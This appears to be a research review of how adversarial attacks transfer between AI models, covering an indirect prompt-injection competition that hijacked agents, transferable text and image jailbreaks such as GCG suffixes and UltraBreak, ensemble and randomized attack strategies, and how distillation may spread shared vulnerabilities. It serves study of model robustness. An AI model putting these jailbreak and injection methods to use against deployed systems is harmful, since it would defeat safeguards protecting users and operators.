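*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents by writing instructions and hiding them in material the agents would read. The researchers grouped successful attacks with nearly the same wording. The 63 attacks in the largest group together worked on nine models and produced 21 of the competition's 41 harmful behaviours.

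The submissions in the group differ by a few words or a sentence, and different versions may have succeeded on different models, so it's possible that no single input fooled all nine.

The researchers also tested whether attacks that had succeeded against one model worked on others. One popular strategy, which imitates a model's written reasoning, succeeded 27% of the time. The researchers advise caution because most of the attacks they reused had originally succeeded against less robust models. Attacks that had succeeded against a robust model might transfer more often.

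In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), prompt injections also led agents into widespread policy violations. Neither competition measures how much an extra surrogate model helps, because participants weren't optimising their attacks against a controlled number of models.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that text jailbreaks carry over more easily than image jailbreaks because transfer depends on where the attack acts. Models trained on similar data respond similarly to the same input, so an attack on the input can transfer. An attack on a model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from the input, transfers only if the other model arranges those numbers in a similar way.

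Their proof uses two networks. The first computes

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is a representation of H numbers and w contains the weights that turn it into an output. The second network uses

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw,

where Q is any invertible matrix. Q cancels out when the second network multiplies the two together, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects them equally.

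Now suppose the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. The attack does the same harm to both only if these two numbers happen to be equal. (The paper gives the condition as wᵀQ = wᵀ, which is necessary only if every possible δ is to transfer.)

If Q is a random rotation or reflection, that almost never happens. The best perturbation against the first network points along w, and the fraction of its effect that survives in the second is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This fraction averages zero, is negative half the time, and has a typical size of

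√(2 / (πH)).

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have H = 4,096, which gives 1.2%. The chance that the fraction exceeds 10% in either direction is below three in a billion.

The proof covers an attack on one network, but it also implies that adding surrogates would not help in this setting. If the held-out network's rotation is independent of the surrogates' rotations, its weights point in a random direction relative to any perturbation the attacker chooses, whether the attacker built that perturbation on one network or on 64.

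Fooling the surrogates would still be easy, because their weights would be nearly perpendicular and the perturbation needed would grow only as the square root of the number of surrogates. This fits the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose image jailbreaks worked on all the surrogates but on no unrelated models.

### Ten classifiers and ensembles of up to seven

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They took 20 images from one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make 1, 3, 5 or 7 of the networks assign the images to another chosen class. In some runs they added the perturbation to the images, and in others to the activations at one internal layer.

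Perturbations of the images worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones. Perturbations of an internal layer fooled the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others, though they sometimes partly succeeded at the earliest layer tested. Attacking more networks had no visible effect on transfer.

This is at most weak evidence against the gains others measured with up to 64 surrogates. The smallest perturbation limit was 0.25, about eight times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The networks also shared a design and training data. Attacks on the images already transferred well from a single network, so adding six more could help only a little. For attacks on internal layers, the result is what we would expect from the rotation argument.

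### Soft prompts

The corresponding experiment on language models used soft prompts, which are continuously adjustable vectors that the attacker feeds to the model alongside the vectors for real words. Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 such vectors against one model at a time and tried them on others with the same H. Across eight models, the soft prompts rarely worked on any model except the one they were optimised against. The optimisation was unstable even on that model, which weakens the evidence, and the experiment didn't test whether optimising against several models would help the prompts transfer.

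Soft prompts transferred between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, saved at different points in three fine-tuning runs. Many worked as well on another version as on the version they were made to attack. For the same text, the internal representations of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

A second similarity measure, CKA, was less informative. It compares which inputs each model represents as alike, and it reached 0.99 even for some pairs of unrelated models. Rotating one model's representations doesn't change CKA, so it can't detect the mismatch in the proof. A high CKA score therefore doesn't show that a soft prompt will transfer.

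The 13 versions also shared most of what they had learned, so the experiment doesn't show that the arrangement of their representations is the cause. A cleaner test would shuffle one model's internal units without changing its outputs. If the theory is right, soft prompts should then stop transferring while text attacks work as before.

### Text attacks on 16 vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues next used GCG to attack 16 vision-language models with text alone. They optimised each suffix against two surrogate models and tested it on the other 14. Success on those 14 ranged from 0 to 100% for a single suffix. It tended to be higher when the target contained the same language model as the surrogates, but sharing a vision component made little difference.

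The suffixes transferred far better than the image attacks, which failed, but some of the transfer was between closely related systems. Without an image, each of the 16 systems is in effect a language model, and several share the same one. The suffixes also transferred better than one would expect from Meade and colleagues' work, given that the language models had received safety training. One possible reason, which Gupta and colleagues mention in another context, is that adding vision to a language model can undo some of its safety training. Every attack used two surrogates, so the experiment did not test larger ensembles.

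### Why do false descriptions transfer better than jailbreaks?

The theory needs an extra step to cover images, because a picture is an input too, and two vision-language models that computed the same function would respond to it identically. Gupta and colleagues argue that pictures nevertheless act like changes to the internal representation of the language model inside each system. In the systems they studied, an image encoder and an adapter called a projector turn the picture into vectors, which the language model reads alongside the text.

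No two models tested had similar projector outputs for the same CIFAR-10 pictures, but models built on the same language model had similar representations again by the final layer. Attacks that bypassed the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors entering the language model did transfer, which suggests that the projector is the obstacle. However, an attacker who can only submit pictures can't set those vectors freely.

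The projector can't be the whole explanation. In 2024, Javier Rando and colleagues also found poor transfer between models that process images and text together from the start, without a separate projector. Gupta and colleagues suspect that those models represent images differently too, but haven't tested this. Commercial models also misdescribed the images built on 12 CLIP-type encoders, even though the attackers had no access to those models' encoders or later stages.

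Causing a false description may be easier than jailbreaking a model. The attack only has to make a cat resemble a dog to the model, which then answers normally, whereas a jailbreak must also overcome training to refuse. Encoders trained to match pictures with captions probably also represent dogs similarly, but nothing in that training would give them a shared representation of "answer harmful requests". The optimisation differs too, since the CLIP attacks alter one picture to resemble one object, while many jailbreaks need a single picture that works with any request, and push the model towards an exact opening phrase.

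The evidence for these explanations is uneven. The projector measurements support the explanation based on similar representations, but they show only a correlation. Experiments described below directly tested changes to the optimisation. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of the task alone, keeping the surrogates, targets, budget and optimiser the same and changing only whether the desired answer is false or harmful. Gupta and colleagues list several differences between their setting and successful image attacks, but say it is unclear which one is decisive.

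### Better image jailbreaks from one surrogate

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a single image against one model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Their attack, UltraBreak, randomly moves, rotates and resizes the image during optimisation and penalises pixel noise. It also rewards answers close in meaning to the desired one, instead of requiring exact words.

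The next table shows how much each part contributed on AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues created. The figures are averages over four held-out models.

| What the attacker sent | Success |
|---|---|
| The plain request | 6% |
| UltraBreak's text, no image | 26% |
| With an image optimised for meaning, but without the image constraints | 30% |
| With an image optimised for exact words, with the constraints | 40% |
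| With an image optimised for meaning, with the constraints | 58% |

The rise from 30% to 58% shows that the optimisation matters for transfer, because the surrogate and the targets stayed the same. About 20 points of the total gain came from the text accompanying the image. On one target, LLaVA-1.6, that text alone succeeded 91% of the time, and the image added less than 2 points. Two of the other targets were Qwen models, like the surrogate, though they came from different training pipelines. Success rose from 10% to 72% on one and from near zero to 36% on the other.

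UltraBreak did little against stronger commercial models. On three small or older commercial models, average success rose from 20% without an attack to 32% with it. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of plain requests and 26% of attacked ones, a difference of about one request if the test used 50, as the rounding suggests. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. Cui and colleagues blame the small size of their surrogate, since attacks built on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL had generally transferred better than those built on a 2-billion-parameter version.

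In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) attribute poor transfer to the fragility of jailbreak images. They found that a tiny change to the pixels or the source model's weights could stop an image from working even on that model. Their method, FORCE, looks for images that tolerate such changes, much as CWA does for classifiers. They used one source model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the main test, they made up to 100 images per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

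On one set of 100 requests, FORCE succeeded 64% to 92% of the time on three models with adapters similar to the source model's, compared with 53% to 84% for a standard attack. Much of that success came from repeated attempts, since FORCE succeeded only 26% to 55% of the time with one image per request. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each gave harmful answers to only two of the 100 requests, even with 100 images per request. The paper reports this as a 100% improvement over the standard attack, which succeeded on one request per model.

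*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates on newer commercial models. Its attack succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17% and 20% for an attack that writes the request into the picture. The comparison doesn't include plain requests, some of which the models might answer without any attack. GPT-5 answered nearly a quarter of the plain requests in the UltraBreak test.

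These targets also weren't held out in the usual sense, because *Jailbreak Connectivity* trains two small classifiers on each target's responses to earlier jailbreak images. One predicts whether the target will answer, and the other whether the answer will be harmful. The attack then optimises an image using these classifiers and the gradients of one open model. On two open targets, removing the first classifier cut success from 70% to 39% and from 79% to 56%. Much of the success therefore came from knowledge of the target, as it did when Papernot and colleagues queried Amazon's and Google's classifiers to train substitutes.

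Each of these attacks used the gradients of only one vision-language model, so none of the gains came from a larger ensemble, though ensembles might still add to them. UltraBreak's images contain shapes that resemble letters, and Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures. If so, averaging over several surrogates should strengthen such shared features, as it appears to do with classifiers. Running UltraBreak on one, two, four and eight surrogates would test this.

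## What if no single input fools every model?

An attacker who can't find one input that fools every model can use several that each fool some of them. If the attacker has only one attempt and doesn't know which model the victim uses, picking one of these inputs at random gives some chance of success against each model. If the attacker can send them all, the goal is to find the fewest inputs that together fool every model.

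### Picking an input at random

*Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which two classifiers both label a point correctly. Moving the point left makes the first classifier err, and moving it right makes the second err, but no move within the size limit fools both. An attacker who always moves the point left never fools the second classifier, while one who chooses the direction by coin toss fools each classifier half the time.

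*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, by Juan Perdomo and Yaron Singer, treats such an attack as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker picks an input and the defender picks a classifier, without seeing each other's choice. The attacker wins if the classifier gets the input wrong. In the example, the attacker can guarantee a 50% chance of winning by tossing a coin. The defender can hold the attacker to 50% by also tossing a coin, because no move fools both classifiers. The value of the game is therefore 50%.

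If no two of K classifiers can be fooled by the same input, the best success rate an attacker can guarantee by choosing inputs at random is 1/K, or 12.5% for eight classifiers. If some input fools all of them, the guaranteed rate is 100% and the attacker has no reason to randomise. Each input fools the same models whether or not it is chosen at random, so randomising can't raise joint success or lift the average success rate above that of the best single input. It spreads the errors more evenly across models, so success depends less on which model the victim has.

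The attacker needs few inputs for the best mixture. For one image and K models, Gross and colleagues give an upper limit of 2ᴷ inputs, one for every possible set of fooled models. A standard result on zero-sum games lowers the limit to K, so five inputs are enough against five networks.

### Finding the best mixture

Perdomo and Singer build the mixture with the multiplicative-weights algorithm:

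1. Give every classifier the same weight.
2. Find the input that fools classifiers with the greatest total weight.
3. Multiply the weight of each fooled classifier by 1 − β, where β is a small number, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, keeping every input, then attack with one of them picked at random.

In the two-classifier example with β = 0.2, if the algorithm first moves the point left, the first classifier's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4, or 44% of the total. The best move is now to the right, which brings the weights back to 50% each. The moves keep alternating, so a random pick from them is equally likely to be left or right. Min-max weighting also shifts weight to the models that the attack hasn't fooled, but it returns a single perturbation.

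If step 2 always finds the best input, the attacker's guaranteed success rate comes within η of the value of the game after (4 ln K)/η² rounds. For five classifiers and an error of 5 percentage points, that is about 2,600 rounds. Perdomo and Singer ran only 30 rounds, after which the error could be as large as 46 points under the proof, but they found that the algorithm converged much faster than the proof guarantees.

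Most of the difficulty is in step 2. Together, K classifiers with C labels each divide the input space into at most Cᴷ regions (kⁿ in the paper's notation), one for each combination of labels. All inputs in a region fool the same classifiers, so the attacker needs only one point from each region within reach. Five classifiers for digits, with three labels each, have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, while five ImageNet networks, with 1,000 labels each, have 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵.

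If the classifiers are linear, every region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Standard methods can then find the region's nearest point efficiently. The regions of neural networks can have much more complicated shapes, so Perdomo and Singer use gradient descent instead.

### When is the best input hard to find?

With a fixed number of linear classifiers, an attacker can check every region in polynomial time. When the number of classifiers grows with the number of input dimensions, there can be too many regions to check, and finding the best input is NP-hard.

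Perdomo and Singer's NP-hardness proof has a gap. They build classifiers that each look at a different coordinate, so the attacker can fool any subset. They then ask for an input that fools classifiers whose weights add up to exactly a given number, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. But an attacker wants the highest total, which is easy to reach here by fooling every classifier.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) supplies the missing argument. Put the input at the origin and suppose that classifier i errs when θᵢ · δ < 0, where θᵢ holds its weights and δ is the perturbation. Finding the δ that fools the most classifiers then means finding a flat boundary with as many of the vectors θᵢ as possible on one side. This is the same problem as training a linear classifier to make the fewest mistakes, which is NP-hard. (The paper writes ≤ instead of <, but then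 an attacker who did nothing would fool every classifier.)

An input that fools every classifier, if one exists, is much easier to find when the classifiers are linear and have two labels. Each classifier adds one linear condition, so the inputs that satisfy all of them form a single convex region. Perdomo and Singer add up how far the input still is from crossing each boundary and show that gradient descent brings this sum as close to zero as desired. This guarantee no longer holds with three or more labels, because a classifier can then choose more than one wrong label and the inputs that fool every classifier may form separate regions.

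Gross and colleagues prove that even deciding whether some bounded input fools every network in a set is NP-hard. The question is already NP-hard for a single network, so the number of models isn't the only cause of the difficulty.

### Average accuracy and the hardest model

Perdomo and Singer tested their attacks on five linear digit classifiers and five ImageNet networks (two ResNets, two VGGs and a DenseNet), using 100 images that all five models classified correctly. The "hardest model" columns in the table show the accuracy of whichever model is right most often on each image, averaged over the images.

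| Attack | Digits: average accuracy | Digits: hardest model | ImageNet: average accuracy | ImageNet: hardest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack built on one model | 80% | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| One perturbation, averaged output | 31% | 55% | 26% | 55% |
| One perturbation, step 2 with equal weights | 12% | 30% | 16% | 36% |
| Random mixture after 30 rounds | 13% | 17% | 15% | 24% |

With a single perturbation, each model is either right or wrong about an image, so the hardest-model figure is the share of images that at least one model still classifies correctly. The joint success rate, the share on which every model is fooled, is 100% minus that figure. For the attack on the averaged output, it was exactly 45% in both tests. On ImageNet, the best attack built on one network fooled about 1.5 of the five networks on average, but it fooled all five on only one image in 100.

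Replacing the averaged output with an objective that drops each network once it misclassifies the input raised joint success on ImageNet from 45% to 64%. The gradient then comes only from networks that are still correct. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new attack took 40 steps and the usual setting for the old one was five, although the researchers also tried nearby settings.

The digit test separates the benefit of random choice from that of a better search. Perdomo and Singer searched all 243 regions exactly and showed that for 30 of the 100 digits, no perturbation within the budget fooled all five classifiers. The mixture still lowered the hardest classifier's accuracy from 30% to 17%. The remaining accuracy all comes from those 30 digits, on which the hardest classifier was right about 56% of the time instead of always.

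Matching this with a single perturbation required a 20% larger budget, and attacking the averaged classifier required a 62% larger one. An attack built on one classifier still failed with a budget about 30 times as large, because the classifiers relied on mostly different pixels.

On ImageNet, the fall from 36% to 24% may come partly from better perturbations found in later rounds, as well as from random choice. How the perturbations are found can matter more than choosing among them at random. When Perdomo and Singer used gradient descent on the digits, the mixture left the hardest classifier with 52% accuracy, a weaker attack than the best single perturbation from the exact search.

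### How few inputs break a whole pool?

An attacker who can send several inputs doesn't need one that fools every model. A short list with at least one input that fools each common model would work against many services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they come to process information in similar ways.

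Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measure this risk with Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR). For one image or request, let k* be the smallest number of altered versions, all within the budget, that together break at least τ of the pool's M models. A model counts as broken if any version fools it. SAR is k*/M, averaged over images or requests. When the attacker must break every model, SAR ranges from 1/M, if one version fools them all, to 1, if each model needs its own version.

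This is the set-cover problem from computer science. Each input corresponds to the set of models it breaks, and the attacker wants the fewest sets that together include the whole pool. Suppose there are six models and three possible inputs:

- Input A breaks models 1, 2 and 3.
- Input B breaks models 4, 5 and 6.
- Input C breaks models 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The best choice is A and B, so k* is 2 and SAR is 0.33. A greedy attacker starts with C, which breaks the most models. Models 1 and 6 remain, and no input breaks both, so the attacker also needs A and B. This takes three inputs, which gives an SAR estimate of 0.5. If breaking four of the six models were enough, C alone would be sufficient.

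The same example shows how SAR relates to the game. C has the best average success, 67%, but never works on models 1 and 6. Picking A or B with equal probability fools each model half the time, which is the value of this game. In general, if every model in the pool is fooled by at least one of k inputs, picking one of them uniformly at random fools any given model with probability at least 1/k.

Real attackers don't have a list of inputs to choose from. The algorithm by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore attacks all the models together, removes those that the resulting input breaks, and repeats this on the rest until it has broken enough models. If a joint attack breaks no models, the algorithm attacks a single model.

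Suppose that each joint attack breaks at least a share α of the models that the best possible input would break at that point. If r more models must fall, some input in the best list breaks at least r/k* of them, so the attack breaks at least αr/k*. The number still needed shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − α/k* at each step, which leads to

k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + (ln τ)/α) · k*,

where k̂ is the algorithm's count. For eight models and a perfect attack (α = 1), the count is at most 3.1 times too high. Before any further training, the pool of eight language models had an average count of 5.4, so the bound would allow a true average as low as 1.8. The real attack is imperfect, and nobody can observe α. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore treat the bound as a guide, not a certificate.

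### Pools of digit classifiers

The researchers first compared three pools of 20 digit classifiers:

- The low-diversity pool contained identical small networks that differed only in their random starting weights.
- The medium-diversity pool used the same design but varied the training images, their distortions and the weight decay.
- The high-diversity pool also varied the design, with 16 convolutional networks and four fully connected ones.

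Pools whose members were about equally robust individually could have very different SAR.

The choice of attack may distort the comparison. The joint attack averaged the losses of the remaining models, so it may have missed perturbations that min-max weighting would find, especially where some models were much harder to fool than others. A varied pool could then appear to need more inputs partly because the attack is worse at finding inputs that fool several models at once.

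The fall in SAR among the 20 students of one teacher probably reflects greater overlap, since each student was about as easy to fool as before. But the appendix doesn't describe a matching pool given the same extra training without a shared teacher, so the extra training itself may have made the classifiers more alike.

### Language models trained on the same outputs

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues fine-tuned two pools on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and then on reasoning attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus. (The paper calls this teacher Opus 4.6 in some places and 4.5 in others.)

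For each of 100 harmful requests, the attack started from ten 20-token strings generated by a model trained to produce jailbreak suffixes. It extended them one token at a time, using candidates from every model not yet broken, and kept those that made a compliant opening most likely on average. The table gives the mean number of strings needed.

| Pool | Models to break | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Opus |
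|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | All six | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models | Three | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models | All eight | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | Four | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

If every request takes at least one string, an average of 1.73 strings per request means that a single string broke all six models on between 27% and 85% of the requests. In the original pool, that share was at most 55%.

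Which teacher reduced the count more depended on the pool. Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced it by 6% for the six models and 25% for the eight. Adding Opus reduced it by a further 44% for the six and 6% for the eight.

### Did the shared teacher create shared weaknesses?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that distillation from a shared model makes shared vulnerabilities worse. But the number of strings an attacker needs would also fall if fine-tuning made the models less likely to refuse. Suppose eight models each need their own string, and fine-tuning then makes two of them answer any harmful request. The attacker now needs only six strings, a drop of 25%, even though the other six models have no more in common than before.

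The paper mentions controlling for models that comply with the plain request, but its stated rule counts them as broken without any attack. The totals therefore still include the effect of weaker refusals.

That effect can be large. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested language models before and after training to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plain harmful requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. Some of the reasoning models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but others had trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the effect doesn't require a shared teacher.

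Even training on refusals can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts. Unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for one model and from 5.7% to 8.3% for another, with no reliable change for the third. The researchers partly blame o1-mini's long, nuanced answers, which discuss the harmful subject without giving dangerous help. Removing those answers reduced or reversed the damage.

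The difference between the two pools partly fits this explanation. The six models were base models without safety training, so they had few refusals to lose, and DeepSeek-R1's outputs barely changed their count. The eight models had already learned to follow instructions or reason, and their count fell by a quarter. Weaker refusals less easily explain the six models' large drop after Opus. Further training may have made their answers more coherent and therefore more likely to count as harmful, but the paper doesn't test this.

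In a third pool, of ten small models, SAR fell by 15.0% during training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The researchers take the faster fall as a sign that SAR is more sensitive to risk across the pool. It suggests growing overlap, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a small loss of robustness in one resistant model can remove an input from the count.

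The search may also work better on distilled models, which would lower the count even if k* stayed the same. The same trend appeared with other attacks, so a quirk of one search is a less likely explanation. However, one of those comparisons is weak because it used 25 requests for the original models and 22 for the distilled ones, with the worst cases selected separately for each.

### Better evidence that students inherit weaknesses

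In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained three student models on the answers of other models, the teachers, to 52,000 harmless prompts. They mixed in 5,120 of each student's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. They tested attacks on the teachers, which received no new training, and so avoided much of the problem with refusals.

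The students came to represent prompts more like their teachers did. The researchers measured this by comparing which prompts each model placed closest together. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for one student-teacher pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two. Jailbreaks that worked well on a student, and new suffixes optimised against it, then worked better on its teacher than before the training.

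Weaker refusals in the student can't make the teacher easier to attack. If anything, weak jailbreaks that fail on the teacher would succeed on the student. The experiment is therefore good evidence that distillation can make two models vulnerable to similar attacks, even when the student isn't trained on the teacher's responses to harmful requests. It doesn't show whether two students of the same teacher become vulnerable to the same attacks, which is what SAR measures in a distilled pool.

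In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) looked for altered images that could reveal whether someone had copied an image classifier. They attacked an ensemble of 18 networks trained on the source model's labels while trying not to fool a control group of 18 networks trained on the true labels.

At a budget of 0.01, new networks trained on the source model's labels gave the attack's chosen wrong answer 85% of the time, compared with 42% for those trained on the true labels, so some weaknesses do pass from a model to its students. But the attack specifically searched for images that fool students more often than independently trained networks. An earlier fingerprinting method didn't search for this difference, and its images worked 17.6% of the time on students and 16.3% on independently trained networks. Typical adversarial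 examples may therefore reveal little about a model's teacher.

The 42% also shows how much overlap can arise without a shared teacher. Lukas and colleagues attribute the overlap partly to similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and to shared training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) examines whether a developer can avoid such overlap by training several accurate models on one dataset so that they rarely fail on the same inputs. It studies ordinary errors, so models that meet its standard could still share adversarial weaknesses.

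A direct test of the distillation claim would start with two identical pools of eight language models. One pool would train on a single teacher's outputs, and each model in the other would train on a different teacher's outputs, with the same prompts and number of steps. Researchers could add a few safety examples to both pools' training data, since 50 were enough to restore a refusal rate above 95% in one of Yong and Bach's models. They would then count how many inputs it takes to fool all the models in each pool, using only requests that every model refuses when asked plainly. If the models in both pools were equally robust individually but the single-teacher pool needed fewer inputs, the shared teacher would be the likely cause.
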